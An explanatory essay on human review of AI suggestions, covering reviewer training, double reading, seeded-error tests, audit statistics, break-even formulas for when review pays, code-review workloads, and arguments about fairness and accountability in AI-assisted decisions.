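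Longer courses do not fully protect doctors from wrong AI advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong advice misled doctors who had taken a 20-hour course, even though only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The 2026 trial required at least ten hours of training, and its signals still raised the doctors' scores, so training had evidently left room for improvement.

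A general warning also doesn't show reviewers which suggestion is wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of the research, found that clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Training in the subject may help more. For instance, a short course based on the system's past mistakes could teach the accounting rule that the online workers got wrong when checking emissions figures.

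### A second independent reader

A second reader can catch what the first one misses. Breast screening programmes in Europe have long had two radiologists read each mammogram, so this remedy has a longer record in routine use than the others. Its value depends on how independent the two readers are and on what happens when they disagree.

In an invented case, two readers review 1,000 yes-or-no AI suggestions, of which 100 are wrong. Each reader catches 60% of the wrong suggestions and wrongly changes 2% of the right ones, and one reader's mistakes are unrelated to the other's.

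| Arrangement | Errors caught | Right suggestions spoiled | Wrong results left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| Two readers; change if either objects | 84 | 36 | 52 |
| Two readers; change only if both object | 36 | 0 | 64 |
| Two readers; a third settles disagreements | 74 | 7 | 33 |

The last row assumes that the third person is right in 80% of disputes. The readers disagree in only about 83 of the 1,000 cases, so the third person adds little work. Most of the added work is the second reading, which doubles the time spent on review. If either reader's objection were enough to change a suggestion, most of the benefit would disappear, because the second reader, like the first, would change some right suggestions to wrong ones.

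These figures are too optimistic if both readers see the same AI suggestion first, since it can mislead them in the same direction. In the extreme case, the second reader misses every error the first one missed. The second reader should therefore not see the first reader's decision or, where the task allows it, the AI's answer. But another human reader isn't always the best use of the money. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI-supported reading did better than standard double reading with much less work.

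### Time and the authority to say no

Most of these remedies need time. BMJ Future Health (2026) criticises the assumption that clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention can also detect and correct the errors of complex AI systems. An employer can work out a reasonable daily limit on cases per reviewer by timing careful reviewers on a mix of easy and hard cases. If a proper check takes six minutes and a reviewer has five hours a day for checks, she can handle 50 cases. An employer with 200 cases a day then needs four reviewers or has to send fewer cases to review.

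Reviewers also need to be able to reject a suggestion without being penalized. When an employer compares reviewers by speed, as Cigna did, every careful objection lowers the reviewer's score. To avoid this, the employer could exclude time spent investigating suspicious cases from its productivity figures.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) tested a redesigned process for AI-assisted social science in which a person made binding decisions at three points instead of giving a stream of approvals. The redesign also limited the language models to reasoning and left data handling and statistical estimation to conventional software. The experiment compared this process with a group of AI agents working without these constraints, over 280 complete research runs. The agents produced critical failures in 72% of their runs, compared with 16% for the redesigned process. Because the redesign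 made both changes at once, it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the human decisions.

Review work also has to be bearable. In the workshops run by Faas and colleagues, people checking AI-assigned marks preferred to look for the system's known weaknesses and settle borderline cases rather than check every answer. They also wanted a clear role and contact with other reviewers. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reports a three-month study of eight tutors overseeing an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students in a real course. Field studies of that length are rare, but eight tutors are too few to establish whether better working conditions help reviewers catch more of the AI's errors.

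### Watching the system across many cases

If an AI system's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, a doctor who sees 20 suggestions a week will on average see two errors instead of one, which she can hardly tell from bad luck. A hospital with 2,000 suggestions a week would have 200 errors instead of 100, and could notice the increase by checking a sample. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and developers to share responsibility for detecting malfunctions, with tools that track changes in how often the system reports a condition and in which patient groups.

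Some problems are visible only across many cases. Lumbroso discusses a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges saw a risk score for each offender and could depart from what it implied. Researchers who analysed many cases together found that judges used this discretion in racially patterned ways, though someone reading the sentences one at a time might have found nothing wrong with any of them.

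Monitoring takes little effort per case, but simple monitoring can miss even a total failure. Suppose half of a hospital's heart recordings are abnormal and a fault reverses every label the system gives. The system will still label half of them abnormal, so a chart of that share will show no change. To catch the fault, the hospital also has to compare some suggestions with answers it knows to be right.

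### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

The evidence for cognitive forcing, confidence signals and different kinds of explanation comes mainly from online experiments and simulated cases. An organisation that adopts one of these methods should test it on its own reviewers during their ordinary work.

Airport security tests its screeners with a well-established method called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, she sees a message that it was a test, and if she doesn't, the message shows what she missed. The system records the result. This measures screeners during their usual work without putting real weapons or bombs in bags. It may also help them stay alert when real threats are rare. AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research, expects clinicians to have the same trouble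 staying alert when their AI systems seldom make mistakes.

An organisation that reviews AI suggestions could proceed in much the same way:

1. Collect mistakes that the system has really made, and have experts agree on the right answer to each. Include omissions, which reviewers often miss, and some mistakes that take real work to find.
2. Add them to the normal workload at a low rate and in the usual format. Tell reviewers that tests take place, but not when.
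3. Make sure that no seeded error can take effect. If a doctor presses send on a seeded draft, the software must hold it back and ask her to answer the patient's real message.
4. Include right suggestions that experts have verified, among them some that look odd, to measure false overrides.
5. Record what the reviewer changed and how long she took. Count a catch only if she corrected the seeded error itself.
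6. Show the reviewer her result soon afterwards.

Airport screeners can learn to recognise test images if the collection is small, and reviewers could learn to recognise seeded errors that are reused, so these errors should be replaced regularly. Seeded errors are also harder to produce than test images of guns, because experts may disagree about whether a sentence in a letter to a patient is wrong.

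### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 seeded errors, or 70%. Her true catch rate could be quite different, because she may have been lucky or unlucky with those 20. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval. If *p* is the share caught, *n* the number of seeded errors and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

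If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from 48.1% to 85.5%, so she may miss about half of all errors or only one in seven. If she had caught 10 of 20 before a training course and 14 of 20 after it, the improvement could easily be due to chance. If she catches 140 of 200, the interval narrows to between 63% and 76%.

It takes a long time to collect that many results. If one case in 100 contains a seeded error and a reviewer checks 50 cases a day, she will see one every two working days. She will need 40 working days to see 20 of them and 400 to see 200. Ten reviewers together could reach 200 in 40 days, which would give a useful figure for the team but only 20 results for each person, too few to justify an employer disciplining or rewarding anyone. Seeding errors more often would produce results faster, but it would also make errors more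 common than they are in real work and probably inflate the catch rate.

Even a precise catch rate can't show whether review reduces mistakes unless the false override rate, the share of correct suggestions that reviewers change, is also measured. Suppose an AI system is right 95% of the time, and the review team catches 70% of its errors but wrongly changes 5% of its correct suggestions. In 1,000 cases, the team corrects 35 of the 50 errors and spoils about 48 of the 950 correct answers. That leaves about 63 mistakes, compared with 50 if the organisation had accepted every suggestion.

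### Auditing approvals as well as rejections

Seeded errors show how reviewers handle the mistakes that testers thought of. To find out how reviewers handle real ones, an expert has to re-examine a random sample of finished cases, preferably without seeing the AI's suggestion or the reviewer's decision. The sample has to include approvals, because every error that a reviewer missed is among them. Organisations may be tempted to audit only the rejections, since there are few of them and each is a visible disagreement.

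In another invented example, reviewers approve 9,700 of 10,000 yes-or-no suggestions in a month and change 300. An auditor examines 100 of the changes and finds that 80 were right, which suggests that the reviewers corrected about 240 errors and replaced about 60 right answers with wrong ones. The auditor also examines 200 of the approvals and finds that six, or 3%, were wrong. If that rate holds for all 9,700, the reviewers approved about 291 errors. On these estimates, the system made about 531 errors and the reviewers caught only 45% of them, which an audit of the changes alone would not have shown.

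This estimate is also rough. With six wrong approvals in a sample of 200, the Wilson interval for the share of wrong approvals runs from 1.4% to 6.4%, so the catch rate could be between about 28% and 64%, even if the figure for corrected errors is exact. The organisation can narrow the range by auditing more approvals. Auditing more rejections would help much less, because most of the uncertainty comes from errors that reviewers approved.

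## When is a check worth its cost?

Where no law or professional rule requires human review, an organisation can decide for itself whether review is worth the time. It needs to know how often its reviewers catch the AI system's mistakes and how often they override correct suggestions. It also needs an estimate of how often the system is wrong and some idea of how much harm each kind of mistake does.

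### What a review gains and loses

Let *p* be the share of AI suggestions that are wrong, *d* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. An error that nobody corrects causes a loss *L*, a right suggestion that the reviewer wrongly changes causes a loss *M*, and each review costs *c* (which stood for the catch rate in earlier formulas). The average gain from reviewing a case is then

*pdL* − (1 − *p*)*fM* − *c*.

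The first term is the harm the reviewer prevents, the second is the harm she does, and the third is the cost of her time. Review is worthwhile if the total is above zero.

In an invented example, a reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 3% of correct suggestions. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

| AI error rate | Errors without review | Errors caught | Right suggestions spoiled | Errors after review |
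|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 27 | 67 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 28.5 | 48.5 |
| 2% | 20 | 12 | 29.4 | 37.4 |

When 5% of the AI's suggestions are wrong, reviewing a thousand of them removes a net of only 1.5 errors. At 2%, the same reviewer nearly doubles the number of errors, so her review does harm if all errors are equally bad.

If all errors are equally bad and review costs nothing, the gain is zero when *pd* = (1 − *p*)*f*, which gives a break-even error rate of

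*p* = *f*/(*d* + *f*).

This reviewer's break-even rate is 0.03/0.63, or about 4.8%. It would fall to 3.2% if she learned to catch 90% of errors, and to 1.6% if she instead cut her false overrides from 3% to 1%. An organisation with a fairly accurate AI system may therefore gain more by teaching reviewers when to leave a suggestion alone than by urging them to be vigilant. Reviewers' catch and false override rates can also change with the AI's error rate, so the organisation should measure them under normal working conditions.

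### When one mistake is worse than another

Errors are seldom equally bad. Suppose a missed error, such as an overlooked blood clot, does ten times as much harm as a false override, such as an unnecessary scan. At an error rate of 2%, the 12 errors the reviewer catches would have done as much harm as 120 false overrides, and she makes only 29.4. Leaving aside the time she spends, review again does more good than harm, and it would continue to do so until the error rate fell to about 0.5%.

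Counting the reviewer's time can reverse the result again. Suppose a missed error takes 200 minutes to fix, a false override takes 20, and a review takes three. At an error rate of 2%, the average review prevents 2.4 minutes of later work and causes 0.6, so it saves 1.8 minutes of later work, which is less than the three minutes it takes. With these figures, the AI system would have to be wrong more than about 3% of the time for review to save time overall.

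*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads fields from financial documents. If the software is right with probability *q* and a reviewed field still has a probability *r* of being wrong, review pays when

*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*.

Suppose reviewing a field costs $1 and reviewers leave 2% of fields wrong. If a mistake in the invoice total costs $200, a person should check the total whenever the software is less than 97.5% likely to be right. If a mistake in the comments field costs $2, a check is worth its cost only when the software is less than 48% likely to be right. A company that sent every field below 90% to a reviewer would check too few totals and too many comments.

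*L* is usually the hardest number to estimate, partly because someone else often bears the loss. Cigna, for instance, expected few patients to appeal its bulk denials, so most wrong denials would have cost it little. An organisation that counts only its own losses will conclude that many worthwhile checks aren't worth doing.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly over time. A system that is wrong 2% of the time over a year could be wrong 1% of the time for 51 weeks and 53% of the time in the other week. Review would do slight harm in most weeks and a lot of good in the bad week, especially if a reviewer noticed the fault and had someone switch the system off. But the experiment with heart sounds showed that reviewers can't be relied on to notice.

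Review may also deter people from exploiting the system. If dishonest claimants discover that nobody reads the claims an insurer's AI system approves, they will probably send more false ones. The error rate would then be higher than the one measured while people were checking.

Reviewers' corrections also show developers where the AI system fails, and regular practice may help reviewers keep their skills. But a review queue delays every case in it, including the ones the system got right.

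Finally, an organisation may owe someone a human decision regardless of how many errors it prevents, even if the formula gives a negative number.

### Reviewing everything, some cases or none

An organisation can review every case, only uncertain or high-stakes ones, a random sample, or none. Reviewing only some cases can work better than reviewing all or none if the organisation can tell which suggestions are likely to be wrong.

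Suppose the system with 20 errors in 1,000 cases has a signal that flags 200 cases for the same reviewer. A useful signal might flag 14 of the 20 errors, while a useless one would flag only four, the number expected by chance.

| Policy | Errors caught | Right suggestions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Review all 1,000 | 12 | 29.4 | 37.4 |
| Review 200, useful signal | 8.4 | 5.6 | 17.2 |
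| Review 200, useless signal | 2.4 | 5.9 | 23.5 |

With the useful signal, the organisation has fewer errors than under any other policy and does a fifth of the work of full review. Six of the remaining errors are among the 800 cases that nobody checks. The AI system is confidently wrong in those six cases, so selective review will never find them.

The AI system's own confidence is the obvious guide to what needs checking, but its reliability varies a lot. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four AI models on six kinds of financial-services document work. When the models gave no confidence rating, a reviewer had no basis for skipping anything. Ahuja calculated that a reviewer needed to check only 49% of the output when the models had to cite their sources and rate their confidence, and that the remaining errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. But when the models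 summarised real company filings, their confidence was almost useless for telling right statements from wrong ones (0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). Ahuja is an independent researcher, and the preprint covers a small set of tasks, mostly with artificial documents.

Experts can test a signal before anyone relies on it. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies a system in which one AI component answers questions about financial reports and another scores the answers. If the score is too low, the first component tries again. Experts check a sample of answers that pass at different score thresholds. The method keeps only the combinations of threshold and number of attempts for which the sample gives strong evidence that fewer than 5% of released answers are wrong. It picks whichever of these releases the most answers without review.

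As the experts checked more answers, the share of questions that could skip review rose from 2.5% to 24.2% on average, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules that relied on consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of answers. Under the better method, most questions still went to a person, and its guarantee applies only if the AI system and the kind of question stay the same after the test.

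People seem to add little to cases in which the AI system is justifiably confident. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy was to let the AI system decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones along with its prediction. Most of the benefit came from dividing the cases, and showing people the prediction added almost nothing. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues), a study of radiologists, concluded that it is usually best to give a case either to a person alone or to the AI system alone, unless people can learn to use AI help better.

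An organisation can also vary the amount of review instead of dropping it. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* describes Sweden's MASAI trial, in which an AI system sorted mammograms for reading by one radiologist or two. A radiologist therefore read even the mammograms that the system rated low-risk, which offers some protection against its confident mistakes.

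High-stakes cases need review even when the AI system is confident. A 1% chance of a $500 error and a 50% chance of a $10 error both have an expected loss of $5. A hospital could let its system answer questions about parking while a doctor reads every message that mentions chest pain. The rule for recognising such messages must not depend entirely on the same AI system, because one misunderstanding could then produce a bad reply and also exempt it from review.

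### Random samples and the case for no review

Reviewing a random sample of cases is mainly useful for estimating how often the system is wrong, including in cases that nobody would otherwise read. It corrects hardly any errors directly. If a system is wrong 2% of the time, a 5% sample of 1,000 cases will contain one error on average.

An organisation also needs that estimate before it stops reviewing. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), another preprint by an independent researcher, models a worker checking drafts. If a draft contains a mistake, she needs five minutes on average to find it and ten to repair it, whereas a missed mistake takes up 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time only if more than 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts contain a mistake.

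To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below *q*, an organisation needs about 3/*q* audited drafts with no mistakes. For a rate of 0.85%, this means 352 drafts. The audits also have to cover the same kind of work, since a system that summarises meetings flawlessly may still misread contracts. After a major software update, the organisation should probably restart the count.

In Lijo's model, a well-informed worker spends less time checking each draft as the AI system improves, but the same 0.85% of drafts go out with a mistake. This holds until the system is so good that she can stop checking. The exact result depends on assumptions about how people find mistakes, but it explains why an employer could buy a more accurate system and see no fall in complaints.

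The model also shows how much time a worker could lose by trusting a system too much. If more than 8.5% of drafts contain a mistake, a worker who thinks the system is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes on each draft, but loses 33.5 minutes once the extra mistakes are counted. Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when told the true rate. This is weak evidence about people, who may not believe what they are told about a system.

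### Can someone undo the mistake?

A mistake that someone can undo usually does less harm, so it justifies less checking beforehand. A patient portal agent could book and rebook appointments by itself but wait for a nurse's approval before cancelling a prescription. A patient can phone to correct a booking at the wrong clinic, but if the agent cancels her prescription by mistake, she may become ill before anyone notices.

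To undo a mistake, somebody also has to notice it and have a reason to act. Nick van Terheyden got Cigna to pay for his blood test only after months of appealing. A decision that takes that much effort to reverse should count as nearly irreversible for people who give up.

### Is checking easier than doing the work?

Ahuja argues that an AI system can be worth using even under full review if checking its output takes much less work than producing it. For example, a reviewer can check a fee copied from a contract into a form by looking at the cited line. Full review saves little time if judging an AI recommendation requires nearly all the reasoning needed to reach one. A reviewer who needs 15 minutes to check work that would take her an hour can become at most four times as fast, however good the system is.

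For drafts, the time saved also has to outweigh any extra mistakes. In Lijo's example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more mistakes per 100 tasks. The tool is worth using if each extra mistake loses less than 600 minutes (18/0.03).

AI drafts of replies to patient messages are a borderline case. Dartmouth researchers say doctors may spend longer editing a draft than they would writing the reply themselves. The researchers did not time any doctors but plan to in later work. They collected 146,000 conversations from one rural health system and used 144,000 of them for training. Their tests used sets of 100 to 300 messages.

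Seegmiller and colleagues estimated the editing by having a language model compare each draft with a clinician's reply and count what the clinician would have to add or delete. Drafts from the best AI models would have reduced clinicians' editing by about 25–26% compared with having no draft. Using one clinician's reply as a draft for another would have reduced it by 24%. Much of the editing therefore reflects differences between clinicians, and heavy editing does not necessarily mean that a draft was dangerous.

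Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that a draft helps substantially only if the doctor edits less than 30% of it. He thinks a doctor who has to change 75% may work harder than if she had written the message from scratch. He reports that doctors he works with save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

In the New York study, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, AI drafts cut the time to answer a message by 6.76%. But the system wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply, which gave staff more to look through. The choice of system matters too. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians compared drafts for 51 messages and thought those from two hospital-managed systems needed less editing than those from Epic, a supplier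 of medical records software. A hospital that wants to know whether drafts save time should therefore measure how long its own staff spend on messages, including on drafts they discard.

### When AI output outgrows the reviewers

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set engineers a target of completing twice as many code changes within a year, with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company roughly reached its target. The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

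The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The share covered by AI review tools rose from about 19% to 84%.

Changes that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They received about 9% more comments but went through no more rounds of review. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds.

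The company saw no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, and developers were not unusually busy with repairs after submitting AI-written code. The missing reviews may have been ones that would have caught few serious errors, in which case they may not have been worth doing. Alternatively, the AI tools may have caught the errors that people would have caught, or the damage may take longer to appear. The researchers warn that their measures miss many defects and that the code may become harder to maintain. They studied only one company, and its developers may have used AI for the safer changes.

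AI reviewers have not clearly solved the workload problem either. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such backlogs to grow: the cost of producing work with AI falls faster than the cost of checking it, so organisations come under pressure to use unverified work.

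He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and set targets for how much and how thoroughly people review the rest. A company could, for example, let AI tools approve corrections to its help pages but require an engineer to read any change to how it handles payments.

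## Does human approval make a decision fair and accountable?

Suppose a public benefits agency helps a woman pay her rent. Its AI system compares her file with tax records, counts her one part-time job twice and recommends cutting her payments by a third. A caseworker approves the cut 40 seconds after opening the case. The agency then writes to tell her that an officer has reviewed her entitlement.

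The caseworker missed an error, but 40 seconds might have been too little time even if the cut had been correct, because the woman may have been entitled to have a person consider her case. If she was entitled only to the right amount of money, she would have no complaint against an agency that paid it without involving a caseworker.

### What a person can add

Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, did not get federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check. The system had flagged her by mistake, and the error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells her story from a book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil.

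A person can weigh facts the system never received, explain the outcome, listen to a reply and answer for the result later. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) is sceptical of human oversight but accepts that officials need discretion, because public policies have vague and conflicting aims that somebody has to fit to each person's circumstances.

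Listening matters most when the official is wrong. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that individuals should have a right to contest AI decisions, in addition to rules for AI systems as a whole. They model this right on due process, the principle in American law that the state must follow fair procedures before it takes something from a person. An audit might reveal that the agency's system double-counts jobs in 1% of cases, but the woman needs somebody to look at her case.

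Philosophers have tried to define the kind of control that would make people responsible for what a system does. The best-known account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study with physicians, explains its two conditions. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. "Tracing" requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper moral understanding of what it does.

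The benefits system fails the tracking condition if neither the software nor the staff would respond to the fact that the woman has only one job. It fails the tracing condition if the engineers understand only how it matches records and the caseworkers understand only how a cut affects tenants. Somebody also has to decide whose reasons count, since the agency's wish to save money may conflict with the woman's need for a home.

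Neither condition requires human approval, so a system could in principle meet both with nobody in the loop. And as *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* points out, people can remain technically in the loop, or legally liable, without being able to control the system.

Giving reasons can also become a formality. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), published on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, discusses a plan in Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, then writes an analysis and a recommendation. A human referee signs the decision if they agree with it and revises it if they don't, in which case the state's employment department investigates the discrepancy.

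The claimant will get written reasons either way, and they may be clearer than before. But a referee with five minutes may not have time to read the transcript, and would then be vouching for reasons without knowing whether the evidence supports them. The investigations may be a sensible way to improve the tool, but they also make disagreeing with it more trouble than agreeing.

### Responsibility without control

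In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) gives a reason to doubt that a signature makes somebody answerable. He holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine learns from the manual what to expect, and so accepts responsibility for what the machine normally does by switching it on. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible.

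Machines that learn while in use do not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. In such cases nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible, which Matthias calls the responsibility gap.

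Matthias rejects the idea that a human reviewer could close the gap in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. He argues that if every machine could have an expert checking it, nobody would need the machine. This does not hold for the many organisations that now use AI to make their experts faster rather than to replace absent ones, but it applies fairly well to the 40-second approval. The agency saves money because the caseworker does not assess the claim, so approving it cannot make him responsible in the way that assessing it would.

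The gap is also narrower than it seems. Matthias himself accepts that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. People can know that a system will make mistakes even if they cannot predict each one, and they decide whether to use it, how to test it and who pays for the damage. If the benefits system does not keep learning after installation, its provider has even less excuse.

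In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish worries that responsibility will land on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made things worse, and newspapers blamed human error. But the operators could not see the water level directly from the control room and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also put up with a recurring filter problem rather than shut down the reactor,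 and had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, argues that the same pattern appears in AI, where a "human in the loop" moves liability to users and contractors while providers disclaim the harm their systems later do. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes what this could mean for a doctor who judges a patient's thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst when an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she follows the tool, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable if the tool is right.

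Experiments suggest that people who delegate work to machines may receive less blame. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), participants judged people who had delegated a task either to another person or to a machine. Participants were more lenient towards those who had chosen a machine when the task went badly, but the choice made no difference when it went well. This is consistent with Elish, because delegating a task is closer to what the agency's leaders did than to what the caseworker did. The public could blame the people who chose the system too little and the person working with it too much, though this experiment tested only judgments of the delegators.

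Reviewers may also feel less responsible without holding anyone else more responsible. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me*, participants who had only one way to intervene felt less connected to the crash, but they did not assign more responsibility to the AI or its developer.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. His argument against relying on them has four steps:

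1. These policies let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People cannot reliably do what the policies ask. They follow bad advice, reject good advice, and often trust a wrong recommendation more when it comes with an explanation.
3. The condition therefore leaves most of the risk in place, but makes the algorithm look safe enough to adopt.
4. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer, although they chose and designed the system.

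Green illustrates the third step with a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, when sentencing. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and needs to be accurate if it is. This is a little unfair, since evidence can carry some weight without being decisive, but the court did defend Loomis's sentence on the ground that the score had made no difference.

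Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief said that the investigation had failed, not the software, and disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet he has also admitted that the system is wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they had not decided to give the police such an unreliable tool.

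An experiment in Switzerland offers some support for the second and third steps. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, most of them students, to predict how well American pupils had done in a maths test, using nine facts about each pupil. Participants could get an estimate from a statistical model or another person, and the researchers told them that the two were equally accurate. Some had to submit the estimate unchanged, while others could adjust it.

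| | Could not adjust | Could adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model over the other person | 66% | 73% |
| Average error, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |
| Confidence in their predictions, out of 100 | 41 | 48 |

Being able to adjust the model's estimates made people more willing to use it and more confident, but slightly less accurate. They changed 63% of the estimates, so they were not rubber-stamping them. They changed the worst estimates a little less often than the rest (60% versus 64%), and by smaller amounts.

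The loss of accuracy was small, and the participants were amateurs who knew only what the model knew. If a pupil's score was unusual for her profile, the model would make a large error and the participants would have no reason to suspect it. The experiment therefore does not test the main argument for human review, that the reviewer may know something the system does not. Choosing a model over a stranger's guess is also very different from a government's decision to adopt an algorithm. Sele and Chugunova say that the trade-off between uptake and accuracy depends on the context.

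Green's second step is too strong if it means that people can never oversee AI. He cites an evaluation in which staff overrode many errors made by a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and radiologists in the Swedish screening trial found more cancers with AI than without it. The evidence supports the weaker claim that nobody should assume oversight works before testing it. This claim still supports most of his argument, because the policies he examined assumed that oversight works.

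Green also complained that none of the policies defined "meaningful" oversight. The UK regulator's draft guidance now comes closer to a definition, but it still does not require organisations to show that their reviewers catch errors. Part of Green's critique would apply even if reviewers caught every error. Making an unjust form of surveillance more accurate does not make it just, and good oversight may only make the surveillance harder to oppose.

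Green would keep human oversight, but he proposes that an agency first publish a written case for using an algorithm, including evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm, and then get approval from the public or an elected body. How much the algorithm should do depends on how far it can be trusted and how much discretion the decision needs.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
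|---|---|---|
| Algorithm not trustworthy | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows it helps | People alone |
| Algorithm trustworthy | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows it helps |

Calculating a rent subsidy from agreed earnings requires little discretion, but deciding whether a tenant who misreported her earnings made an honest mistake requires a lot. An agency that buys one system for both tasks and assigns one caseworker to review its output has skipped the question Green wants answered first, which is how much discretion each task requires.

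### Should review end where AI does better?

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises a proposal by Nicholson Price, an American law professor, to move medicine towards AI that does not depend on constant checking by clinicians. Price thinks that, for now, hospitals should give clinicians limited, clearly defined oversight roles, with training and support. In the longer term, he thinks regulators should test whether AI systems work safely with minimal oversight, and experts should check random samples once the systems are in use. He argues that such systems could help most in places with few specialists, where requiring expert review may leave patients with neither the AI nor the expert.

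Price's own evidence shows how much those tests would have to cover. A system that detected pneumonia on X-rays worked well in the hospital where researchers developed it but failed in others, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings rather than signs of disease. Approval based on results from one hospital would not have revealed the problem and, as Price argues, a clinician might not have noticed it either.

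If the only aim is to reduce errors, there is little reason to keep human review where tests like these show that AI does better alone. Suppose caseworkers wrongly cut benefits for 6% of claimants and an AI system would do so for 3%. Among 100,000 claimants, keeping the caseworkers would mean that 3,000 more people wrongly lost benefits. Anyone who thinks each claimant is owed a human decision has to explain why that justifies the additional errors.

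Huq considers four possible justifications for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, the person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the state's duty to give reasons and treat people as individuals, and harm to others. He concludes that none supports a general right. Instead, he proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. He considers machine decisions feasible in some areas, including welfare, but not for many matters that courts now settle at trial, because machines need large numbers of similar past cases.

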